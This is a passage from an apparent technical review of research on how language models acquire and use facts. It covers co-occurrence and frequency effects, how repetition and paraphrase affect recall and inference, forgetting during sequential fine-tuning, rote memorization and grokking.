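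Fine-tuning may still account for part of the failure on two-step questions. The models that Shi tested answered 51% to 54% of these questions correctly when the facts came from their original training, compared with 30% for newly taught facts. Pretraining presents a fact in many more contexts than seven sentences, so the difference could come from variety rather than the stage of training. Two-step questions are also hard even when the facts are familiar, since the models still failed on nearly half of them. Repeating the comparison of plain and indirect texts with a model trained from scratch on ordinary text would help to separate these causes, but nobody has done this.

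The indirect texts may have succeeded because of their format, since two of their three forms are quiz questions. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao et al.) found that models use new facts much better after training on questions and answers than after training on documents. It also found that fine-tuned models still struggle to apply the facts in several steps, even after training on similar examples. The question format therefore probably contributed to the 92.5%, but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

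### Frequency in large pretrained models

If models rely on co-occurrence, their wrong answers should tend to be words that often appear near the subject. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. Kang and Choi had the model complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is" and counted how many training documents contained both the subject and each possible answer.

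When the candidates were limited to plausible answers for each type of fact, choosing the one that appeared most often with the subject gave the right answer about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J did. In 38% of its errors, GPT-J chose a word that appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. For example, it gave London as Tim Mitchell's birthplace instead of Detroit. His name appeared with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19.

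For the rarest facts, the share rose to 95%, but that number overstates the effect. When the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any plausible mistake will have a higher count. Stronger evidence is that the wrong answers to these questions appeared, on average, in about a quarter of the documents that mentioned the subject, while the correct answers appeared in about 1%.

Fine-tuning improved overall accuracy without removing the bias toward words that often appeared together in pretraining. Even facts included in the fine-tuning data were harder to learn if their words had rarely appeared together. When Kang and Choi left the most predictable facts out of the fine-tuning data, the model learned more of the rare facts that remained but did no better on unseen rare ones. In larger models, including GPT-4, accuracy also correlated with how often a fact's words appeared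 together, although the test had to use GPT-J's training text as a stand-in for theirs. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) similarly found that larger models remember popular facts better but improve little on rare ones.

Frequency also matters in calculations. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave GPT-J multiplication problems with two worked examples in the prompt, and it solved 35.9% of them. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth in the training text than when it was among the least common tenth. The gap was 16.8 points for addition, which the model did well, and nearly vanished for converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero.

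These results can't show that frequency caused the difference, because round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply. Newer models handle arithmetic of this size easily, so the figures describe how models of that generation performed on a task they had only partly learned.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared several tasks with a measure they call distributional memorization. They paired a phrase $q$ from a question with a related phrase $a$ from its answer and used document counts $C$ to estimate

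$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{C(q,a)}{C(q)},$$

the share of training documents containing $q$ that also contain $a$. Distributional memorization is the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities that the model gives to the same phrases. A value of 1 would mean that the model ranks phrases exactly as the counts do.

The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 for short phrases and grew with model size. It fell with model size on a broad exam covering many subjects, and was not statistically significant for translation or school mathematics. Recall of facts therefore follows the training counts more closely than reasoning does, at least in these models, which had up to 12 billion parameters.

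Wang and colleagues also ran two checks that went beyond correlation. First, they compared how training documents and test questions would change the model's weights, and estimated that documents containing both phrases influenced the answers more than documents containing only the answer phrase. Second, they rewrote the instructions in the prompt. The largest model answered 28.7% of trivia questions correctly when the instructions resembled the training text and 23.2% when they did not. Rewriting the instructions hardly affected performance in mathematics.

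A correlation with frequency doesn't prove that a model has learned a shortcut, because a fact that appears in more documents also gives the model more chances to learn the relation. None of these studies isolates repetition. Canada and Ottawa appear together in news reports, travel guides and school essays, so a higher count usually means more wordings as well as more exposures, while extra passes over one page repeat the same wording. The study by Dai and colleagues comes closest to isolating repetition, because it tracks the same model on the same training questions over successive epochs.

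Newer evidence also suggests that a model's ability to use a fact depends on more than frequency. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support new inferences, from inert facts, which the model can only recall. The best predictor of whether a fact was active was whether a simple probe could read it from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. This predicted use better than recall did, and it remained predictive after the researchers controlled for recall and for how often the subject appeared in training.

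### From co-occurrence to something more

Models sometimes abandon the first shortcut they learn. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on transcripts of adults and children talking, with notes describing the scene. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn the connection between "book" in the notes and "book" in speech.

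The researchers measured this by how much more predictable the spoken word became when the scene contained the matching object instead of a different one. At many points in training, they also checked how well simple co-occurrence counts explained which words showed the largest gain in predictability. The counts explained a growing share of the differences between words early in training and a shrinking share later, while the gain kept growing. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the written notes with images.

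The shift depended on the model's design. In an LSTM, an older kind of network that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, the fit to co-occurrence kept rising with more training, but the gain stayed small and the model did not turn the statistic into anything more useful.

This experiment tests links between words and scenes described in the prompt, not facts that a model must recall from its weights. The weaker fit to co-occurrence also doesn't show exactly what the model learned instead. The results may differ from those for the invented countries because the shortcut leaves more unexplained here. Co-occurrence counts alone predict conversation poorly, so the loss stays high enough for training to favor a better method. With 40 facts in plain sentences, the counts predict nearly everything, and further passes over the same sentences leave the model very little to correct.

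## Do extra passes harm the use of a fact or only fail to help?

Repeating a fact in the same words usually makes a model slightly better at using it or has no effect. Repetition does harm in more extreme conditions, such as when the training data contains little else or the same statement appears very many times. The worst damage measured so far was to other facts. In one experiment, a model learned twenty facts one after another, each from a repeated statement, and then correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen.

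### Three claims about repetition

Showing that repetition does harm requires a different test from showing that it fails to help. The harm can affect the repeated fact or other facts.

| Claim | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | The same model after few and many repeats | Recall improves, but accuracy on new questions about the fact stays level |
| Harm to the same fact | The same model after few and many repeats | Accuracy on questions about the fact falls |
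| Harm to other facts | Models that trained on different amounts of repeated text | Accuracy falls on facts that the repeated text doesn't mention |

Many studies compare repeated wording with varied wording, which doesn't show whether extra identical passes help, harm or have no effect on a model's use of a fact. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly after ten identical copies of a biography and 70% after ten reworded versions. The reworded versions worked better, but the identical copies may have raised the score from 5%, left it at 20% or lowered it from 30%. Only a test of the same model after fewer copies would show which.

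### Facts inserted during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model whose intermediate versions and exact training data order are public. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted 40 passages ten times word for word, another 40 ten times with different wording each time, and the last 40 only once. The insertions were 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens, so nearly all of the training text was still ordinary.

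The researchers tested three levels of learning from each passage, each time measuring the log probability that the model gave to the last words of a sentence. For memorization, they copied the sentence from the passage. For semantic generalization, they reworded the sentence but kept its ending. For compositional generalization, they wrote a new sentence whose ending follows from several statements in the passage.

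Each insertion raised the log probability at all three depths, and the gain then faded until the next insertion. Memorization gained the most and composition the least. The first insertion had the largest effect, and later ones had roughly equal effects. Identical copies raised the log probability more than paraphrases did at every depth, but the two had reached similar levels about 1,000 steps after the insertions ended.

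Ten identical exposures improved even the composition scores, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that extra passes don't help a model use a fact. But Chang and colleagues didn't test whether the model could produce the answers, and a large relative rise in a tiny probability may not change what it writes. Some of the composition tests were also easy. One was about which of Mars's moons was the partner in a diplomatic initiative, and the passage names the moon.

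### Do duplicated facts fade faster?

Chang and colleagues also report that models forget faster when they train on duplicated text, and they suggest that this helps to explain why removing duplicates improves models. They measured the gain $g$ in log probability compared with its level before the first insertion, and tracked how much of the peak gain remained after the last insertion. That share fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps $t$ since the peak:

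$$\frac{g(t_2)}{g_{\text{peak}}} - \frac{g(t_1)}{g_{\text{peak}}} \approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

If the decay constant $a$ is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its peak gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. For the 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, the constant for memorization was 0.25 after duplicates and 0.21 after paraphrases. For composition, it was 0.20 and 0.15.

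The main results contain nine such comparisons, covering three stages of pretraining and three depths. The appendix repeats them for a 1-billion-parameter model and for batches of 128 text sequences instead of 2,048. A batch is the text the model processes before each update of its weights. The table shows how often each kind of text faded faster.

| Training | Duplicates faded faster | No difference | Paraphrases faded faster |
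|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, full batch | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 billion parameters, full batch | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 billion parameters, small batch | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 billion parameters, small batch and constant step size | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Duplicated facts faded faster than paraphrased ones in seven of the nine main comparisons but in only seven of the other 24. With small batches, no difference was larger than 0.03. The duplicated and paraphrased passages also described different subjects, which could produce small differences. The evidence that duplicated facts fade faster is therefore weak outside the main setting. In the main setting, the duplicated facts gained more at first, then lost a larger share of that gain and ended about level with the paraphrased ones, so the experiment doesn't show that duplication did any harm.

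The decay constants may matter more for the spacing of repeats. Chang and colleagues extended the fitted lines to estimate that the larger model's gain in memorization from ten duplicates would disappear after about 100 billion tokens of other text, or about 3 billion with the small batch. They suggest that a model can't accumulate a fact if its appearances are further apart than some such threshold. By that estimate, in a run of several passes over 570 billion unique tokens, a fact stated on only one page would come back too late to build on the previous pass. However, the researchers followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion, so the 100 billion estimate is a long extrapolation.

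### Better recall without better use

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, measured verbatim memory and memory for facts separately. They used GPT-4o to invent events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn the sheets into documents in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on 5% fictional text and 95% ordinary web text, then tested verbatim memory with exact 50-token continuations and memory for facts with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document.

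Models trained on the fact sheets reached almost zero loss on them but improved the least on the questions. Models trained on the more varied documents improved the most, including when the researchers left out one style entirely. However, the training set had only about 66 fact sheets, so the models also repeated them much more often than they repeated the documents. The comparison therefore changes both the number of passes and the variety of the text. When the researchers raised the fictional share to 50% or 100% in further trials, the models appeared to memorize the text without any period in which they generalized from it.

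The gains on questions are also partly misleading. When the researchers kept a third of the events out of training, accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as accuracy on questions about the others. The models had probably learned what GPT-4o's invented answers tend to look like, as well as some of the facts.

A score can also fail to distinguish between stating a fact and using it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) graded every answer twice to separate the two. Most of their invented facts contradict common knowledge. One is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and a question tests whether the model can work out if a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepts only the right conclusion, that the container would melt. Lenient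 grading also accepts an answer that states the fact without answering the question. A large gap between the two scores means the model can state the fact but can't apply it.

The researchers fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on one fact at a time. They trained some models on the fact's statement repeated in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after training on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples.

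They also extended the training on repeated statements from 24 steps to 192. Accuracy stayed high on questions that asked the model to recall or rephrase the fact, but it did not improve consistently on questions that required the model to apply the fact or combine it with other knowledge. This is good evidence that extra passes do not help the model use a fact, because the model and the text stayed the same as repetition increased, but it comes from a single training run.

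Some of the varied examples stated consequences similar to those in the test questions, which might have given them an unfair advantage. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4, so worked applications were not necessary to narrow it.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, found a similar pattern in conditions close to real pretraining. They resumed pretraining the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from late in its run, with its original data and settings, and inserted a set of documents the model had not seen into each of the next 100 steps. The documents were computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. Factual questions tested something a document states, while inference questions required a conclusion drawn from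 one or more statements.

| Training | Factual, log probability | Factual, multiple choice | Inference, log probability | Inference, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the insertions | −16.3 | 34.3% | −14.8 | 41.3% |
| Original documents repeated | −10.0 | 37.2% | −12.9 | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases in rotation | −10.3 | 37.5% | −12.5 | 41.7% |

Repeating the original documents made the right answers about 500 times as probable on average for factual questions and about seven times as probable for inference questions. Yet accuracy on the multiple-choice inference questions rose by only 0.8 points, or fewer than three of the 322 questions. Training on paraphrases did no better. Accuracy reached 50.9% when the researchers replaced the documents with blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages that explained the same material, so the model could have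 learned more from the same number of tokens.

Behnia and colleagues trained their tiny models for much longer, showing them each artificial fact roughly 19,000 times, and some models still couldn't produce low-variety facts in unfamiliar patterns of filler. Low variety only delayed learning when all ten patterns placed the two parts of a fact in the same positions, but when the positions varied, facts that had appeared in only one or two patterns failed to transfer. Models with one layer and with ten layers failed in the same way as the main four-layer model.

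Gains from repetition also ended early in *MeMo* (2026), which fine-tunes memory models for practical use on as many as 1.6 million question-and-answer pairs. Most of the models reached their best accuracy after the second pass, and later passes brought marginal gains or mild losses. *MeMo* attributes this to overfitting, because the pairs repeat much of the same wording. The text for each of three tasks compresses to 14–18% of its original size. The small declines are at most weak evidence that extra passes do harm.

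### When more repeats reduce the use of a fact

When Lee and colleagues inserted documents into batches of only 64 sequences, the log probability that the 7-billion-parameter model gave to the right answers to inference questions rose for about 20 exposures, levelled off and then dropped sharply. Rotating the original documents with nine paraphrases kept it rising until about 40 exposures. The 1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with paraphrases than without.

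The decline almost disappeared at a batch size of 256. Larger batches contain more ordinary text, which probably keeps the model from fitting the repeated documents too closely. With so little decline to prevent, paraphrasing had little benefit at this batch size, and it made two of the models slightly worse at factual questions.

Lee and colleagues use this result to reconcile two earlier findings. Paraphrases greatly improved knowledge extraction in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, which used batches of 96 sequences, but had no lasting advantage in the experiments of Chang and colleagues, which used batches of 2,048. Batch size may explain part of the difference, but the experiments also differed in training and testing. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on biographies and then asked them direct questions. Chang and colleagues started from a model already trained on hundreds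 of billions of tokens and measured log probabilities.

*How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the decline also appeared in models of 137 million to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch on ordinary text. The researchers took 28,108 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into one sentence, such as "The capital of X is Y." They removed paragraphs that mentioned these facts from 58 billion tokens of educational web text, then inserted each sentence between 10 and 10,000 times. They tested each fact with a four-option multiple-choice question and counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

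As the number of insertions grew, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, eventually below that of a model that had trained without the inserted facts. Lv and colleagues fitted the curve

$$P(F) = a\,F^{b}\,e^{-cF},$$

where $P$ is accuracy and $F$ is the number of insertions. The power $F^b$ describes the benefit of more exposures, and the exponential describes the damage, which dominates when $F$ is large. The peak comes at $F = b/c$. Larger models were more accurate at the same number of insertions but reached their peak sooner. With 75 billion or 100 billion tokens of training text, the peak moved to higher numbers of insertions.

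These results show that heavy repetition can reduce accuracy on questions about the repeated facts. They don't show that repeating a particular fact damages the model's knowledge of that fact, because every fact was inserted the same number of times. If a sentence has about ten tokens, inserting every sentence 10,000 times comes to roughly 2.8 billion tokens, or about 5% of the training text. Other experiments have found that repeating a small pool of text that heavily can damage a model's predictions in general, which may lower its accuracy on any question. Lv and colleagues did not test whether the models could still complete the original sentences, which would have helped to distinguish general damage from damage to knowledge of the repeated facts.

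The same study also has evidence that variety is of limited importance. With 100 insertions per fact, the smallest models did better when the insertions used ten different sentences instead of one. Larger models gained little, and using 100 different sentences did not change the conclusion. The test may have been too easy to reveal a difference, though, because a model can answer such direct questions from word co-occurrence alone.

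Behnia and colleagues provide more direct evidence that low-variety training can damage a model's existing knowledge. They took a model that had seen each fact in nine of the ten patterns, replaced its output layer with an untrained one, and continued training with each fact in only one pattern. When they froze the rest of the model, the new output layer learned to produce the facts correctly even in unfamiliar patterns. When they trained the whole model, its performance in unfamiliar patterns dropped because the training damaged internal features it needed there.

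Behnia and colleagues also found a harm that concerns the text around a fact rather than the fact itself. When the filler followed different statistical rules in different patterns, long training with low variety made the models worse at predicting the filler in unfamiliar combinations of fact and pattern. In a real model, this would resemble growing difficulty in writing about a familiar subject in an unfamiliar style.

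*Forking* (2026) examines a mechanism that could produce such declines. Repeated training raises the probability of continuations the model has seen. Because the probabilities for the next token must add up to one, other continuations become less likely, possibly including a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. This would explain why recall can keep improving while answers to new questions get worse, although none of the studies of invented facts tested this mechanism directly.

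### Damage to other facts

O'Neill and colleagues also fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on twenty facts in sequence, starting each round of training from the weights the previous round had produced. They then tested the model on the first nineteen facts with new questions.

Strict accuracy on the earlier facts was 1% when every round used a repeated statement and 46% when every round used varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. These differences could arise because varied examples make a fact more durable or because repeated statements about later facts do more damage to earlier ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained the model on one original fact and then on the same ten later facts, using either kind of text at each stage. They did this for 24 original facts, with three runs each. The table gives strict accuracy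 on the original fact.

| Text for the ten later facts | Original fact from repeated statements | Original fact from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

Using examples with varied wording for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the original fact changed accuracy by −2.4 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Varied wording therefore helped the model use a new fact right after training, but whether the model could still use that fact after further training depended on the later text, not on how varied the fact's own examples were.

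The repeated statements did not completely erase the earlier facts. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log probability of one standard sentence about each fact throughout the sequence. In 54 cases, the model learned a fact from repeated statements but failed every strict question about it at the end. In the median case, the sentence still kept 69% of the log probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. About 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a fact the model had learned later. For example, the sentence about Zorvathine could still be likely under the model, but the model might answer a question about Zorvathine with something about a different invented subject.

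O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as the model losing access to the facts, not losing the facts themselves. The evidence is indirect, because it relies on one sentence per fact and doesn't show that the answers could be recovered. A familiar sentence can stay probable as a string of words after the model loses whatever connection it had between the subject and the fact.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from repetition itself. Training for 24 steps on one repeated statement changed the weights more overall than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting. Repeated training that changed the weights less might therefore do less harm. The experiment also didn't vary the number of repeats in the sequence, so it shows that repeated wording is much worse than varied wording for facts learned earlier, but not that each extra pass increases the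 damage.

Even varied examples considerably damaged the model's other abilities. After twenty rounds, its accuracy on a set of 100 unrelated tasks, mostly school mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. When the researchers put the forgotten facts back into the prompt, the model applied and combined them correctly 77.4% of the time, so it had mostly kept the ability to reason with a fact but lost the ability to retrieve it.

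Kirchenbauer and colleagues found no comparable side effect when fictional documents made up 5% of the training text. Their models became worse at predicting the answers to questions about real trivia, but training on ordinary web text alone produced a similar decline, so the fictional text probably caused little of it. The contrast with the sequential experiment fits the idea that the surrounding text protects older knowledge, although the two studies used different models and tests.

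### How far the results carry over to pretraining

The experiments differ greatly in how often they repeated a fact and how much other text came with it, and both affect what a builder can conclude.

| Experiment | Exposures per fact | Other text in training | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 10 | Almost all of each batch | Small benefit, no harm |
| Lee and colleagues, batch of 1,024 | 100 | Most of each batch | Almost no benefit for inference |
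| Lee and colleagues, batch of 64 | Up to 100 | Much less in each batch | Harm to the same facts after about 20 exposures |
| Lv and colleagues | 10 to 10,000 | 58 to 100 billion tokens | Harm at high counts, to the same facts or in general |
| O'Neill and colleagues, one fact | 24 to 192 steps | None | No benefit for application |
| O'Neill and colleagues, twenty facts | 24 steps each | None | Harm to other facts from repeated wording |
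| Behnia and colleagues | About 19,000 | Artificial filler only | No benefit when variety is low and positions vary |

Ordinary pretraining seems unlikely to directly harm a model's use of a repeated fact, because it usually makes only two to five passes and a page reappears only after the rest of the corpus. The clear declines came after about 20 exposures in quick succession, or after far more exposures spread through a run. Harm is more plausible when a builder repeats a small dataset dozens of times during fine-tuning, especially with small batches. It is also possible when many web pages copy the same sentence.

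The claim that extra passes don't help a model use a fact is better supported for fine-tuning than for pretraining. O'Neill and colleagues used facts that contradict what the model already knows, which may be harder to learn to apply than new facts that fit with it. In the two experiments closest to pretraining, repetition made inferred answers more probable but hardly changed the model's choices. Such a gain might be enough to change the answer if the starting probability were higher, and repetition does help in some other settings. However, Chang and colleagues spaced their ten insertions about 400 million tokens apart, and full passes over a large corpus can be more than a thousand times further apart, so a second or third pass may help less than their results suggest.

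The harm to other facts matters mainly to developers who update a finished model with one new fact after another. Pretraining mixes millions of subjects, so the facts a model sees after any one document rarely all come as repeated statements. A developer who adds a few new facts each week by repeating a sentence about each one would be much closer to the experiment's conditions.

Behnia and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data leaves out much of the structure of real language. Their result shows that more training can't always make up for low variety, but it doesn't show how often extra training fails to do so in a large model. Real training text also states many facts in several ways, and in the biography experiments, this variety made other facts easier to extract.

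Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. *Forking* cites research finding that such models overfit repeated text more than ordinary ones and deteriorate after fewer repeats. A repeat count that was harmless in one of these experiments may therefore be less safe for mixture-of-experts models.

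## When does rote memorization help a model use facts?

Rote memorization can help a model use facts when the repeated text contains the same cues as the later questions and the model also practices using facts in the way it will need to. In one experiment, models memorized invented facts in an artificial format, trained briefly on ordinary questions about half of them, and then correctly answered most questions about the rest. In another, small models learned to combine facts only after about a thousand passes. Repetition also helps models learn to write long worked solutions, but that is a procedure rather than a set of facts. None of these experiments repeated ordinary documents during pretraining.

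### Memorizing with a meaningless token

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, taught a pretrained model invented facts in two phases, memorization and then questions. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a book's author or a person's mother. In the memorization phase, the model trained for up to 20 passes on bare strings such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". [X] was a new token with no meaning of its own, and it always stood for the same relation. In the question phase, the model trained on ordinary prompts about only some of the facts, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The researchers then tested it on all 100 facts per relation, using ten wordings it had not seen.

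The table gives results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The runs with a memorization phase made ten passes over the strings and one over the ordinary prompts. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the model directly on ordinary prompts about all 100 facts.

| Training | Prompt wordings | Training tokens | Accuracy on new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 6 passes | 1 | 66,000 | 55.3% |
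| Ordinary fine-tuning, 10 passes | 1 | 110,000 | 52.4% |
| Memorization, then prompts about 50 facts | 1 | 105,500 | 76.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 1 pass | 10 | 239,000 | 91.2% |
| Memorization, then prompts about 10 facts | 10 | 123,900 | 88.8% |
| Memorization, then prompts about 50 facts | 10 | 219,500 | 90.7% |

With only one prompt wording, memorizing first raised accuracy by more than 20 points. With ten wordings, it did not raise accuracy, but it came close to ordinary fine-tuning with about half the training tokens. In ordinary fine-tuning, ten passes over one wording gave 52.4% accuracy and one pass over ten wordings gave 91.2%, although the model saw each fact ten times in both cases.

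Extra memorization passes over the same text also improved the model's use of facts. For the facts about authors, the model could complete every memorized string after six passes, so further passes could not improve its recall. Yet after the same question phase, it answered 89% of the newly worded questions if it had made six memorization passes and 98% if it had made ten. The probability it gave to the right author rose from 0.41 with six passes to 0.62 with ten and 0.69 with twenty. After ten memorization passes, training on a prompt about a single book was enough for the model to answer about three-quarters of the questions about all 100 books.

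The scoring was somewhat lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the generated text, and each subject was paired with only one name. After both phases, the model also produced that name 26% of the time when the prompt followed the subject with small talk about the weather or the weekend. It may therefore have answered some questions correctly by giving the name paired with the subject regardless of the question.

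Accuracy improved less on harder uses of the facts. When the question phase used reversed prompts about half of the mothers, accuracy on reversed questions about the other half rose from 0% to 26%. Accuracy on two-step questions stayed at 14% with up to 15 memorization passes and jumped to 36% with 20, but there was no such jump on a multiple-choice version of the test.

Wu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that their method leaves unrelated knowledge intact. Scores on a general exam fell from 39% to 33% after memorization but recovered after the question phase. However, at the settings where the model learned more than 90% of the new facts, its multiple-choice accuracy on ten kinds of unrelated real facts fell from 71% to between 41% and 56%.

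### Why questions worked here and failed on the biographies

Fine-tuning on questions failed in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, most likely because their models had tied each fact to the details before it in the biography. But in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", only the name and the relation marker come before the answer, and a question supplies both.

The mixed-training experiments of Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. They measured how well a simple classifier could predict a person's job from a model's internal state after the model had processed either the biography up to the job or only the person's name and the phrase that introduces the job. With only the name and phrase, the classifier was 47.8% as accurate as with the fuller text for a model trained on biographies first and questions later, and 81.6% as accurate for a model trained on both together. Both models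 were pretrained, so pretraining alone does not make biographies usable.

When Wu and colleagues left out [X] and trained on the two names alone, with the answer directly after the first name, the question phase did not improve performance on new wordings. The model seems to need a marker shared by all facts of the same kind, so that a few questions can give the marker a meaning. During the question phase, the model's internal state after a name and [X] became more similar to its state after a newly worded question, but no more similar to its state after small talk.

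Rote memorization teaches a model a pairing, and later training can attach almost any meaning to it. In one experiment, a model memorized 100 pairs of mothers and children and was then fine-tuned on the false claim that 50 of the mothers abused their children. It extended the claim to the other 50 pairs while still answering the original questions correctly.

The preceding text probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models usually failed even on the birth date, which came directly after the name. Those models were also trained from scratch and had to store far more facts, while Wu and colleagues used pretrained models and at most a few hundred facts. Nobody has trained the same model on both formats at the same scale, so how much each difference matters is unresolved.

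### Combining facts after very long training

Grokking is improvement on new examples that comes long after a model has fitted its training data almost perfectly. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found it in models that had to combine stored facts without writing out any steps. They created 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 basic facts. Chaining two basic facts gives a derived fact. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. Each entity and relation was a single token, so the wording of a fact could not vary.

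The models trained from scratch on all the basic facts and some of the derived ones, and the test used derived facts that they had not seen. The result depended on the ratio

$$\phi = \frac{\text{derived facts in training}}{\text{basic facts that they combine}}.$$

With $\phi = 7.2$, a model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new derived facts was at most 9.2%. Accuracy then rose to almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. With batches of 512 examples, fitting the data took roughly 23 passes and generalizing took more than 1,000. At $\phi = 18$, accuracy on new derived facts reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio $\phi$ made no difference, so more examples of combining facts could replace extra passes, but a larger set of facts could not.

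Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much a model has to store. With $A$ basic facts, a model that memorizes every training example stores about $(1+\phi)A$ facts, here $8.2A$. A model that looks up one fact and then the next needs at most two copies of each basic fact, or $2A$. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but weight decay keeps favoring the solution that stores less after the training loss has almost stopped falling. This also explains why a higher ratio $\phi$ speeds up the change.

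The models could not combine every fact they had stored. The researchers kept 5% of the basic facts out of all the derived examples, so the models saw them only in isolation. Accuracy on combinations of these facts was still zero after two million training steps. The model looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, and nothing in training pushes it to store a copy in the upper layers unless the fact has appeared as a second step. In a task that compared two entities, the model could look up both facts in the same layers, and it succeeded on facts it had never seen in a comparison.

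*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models that apply the same layers repeatedly, so they don't need a second copy. These models learned to combine the 5% of facts after about a million steps. When the training data also included examples that used each of those facts in both positions, the models reached the same result within 300,000 steps. Long training made up for the missing examples, but it took much more computation. It also did not teach the models a general rule. After fine-tuning on new facts, they could use a new fact as the first step of a chain but usually failed when it was the second.

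### Tests closer to real text

*2WikiMultiHopQA*, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, has only about 0.5 derived facts for each basic one. Earlier experiments had suggested that even slow grokking needs a ratio of about 3.6. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter model on questions from this set, and it fitted them perfectly but showed no late improvement. They then used a language model to generate extra facts and questions, some of them false, which raised the ratio to between 6 and 8.

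With the extra data, accuracy on facts that training had never combined rose from 59% to 96% for comparisons, such as whether two places are in the same country. For two-step questions, it rose only from 3% to 7%, consistent with the earlier failure on facts that had never appeared in a chain. The researchers had also reduced the facts in these tests to short triplets, such as "Louvre Museum, country, France". When the model trained on full Wikipedia paragraphs, accuracy on new combinations improved only modestly, even for comparisons.

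Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report a similar delay in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its benchmark scores rose long after its loss on related training text had levelled off. But OLMoE trained on most of its text only about once, so the delay is not evidence that extra passes help. The loss on a document could level off before the model had trained on it, because training on other text had already made that document predictable.

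### Repeating worked solutions

The largest benefit from repetition comes from fine-tuning on long worked solutions. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions that other models had written, many of them thousands of tokens long. Every run in the table below had 51,200 training steps with one solution per step, so a model could train on 51,200 solutions once or on 3,200 solutions 16 times. The scores are average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

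| Passes | Different solutions | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

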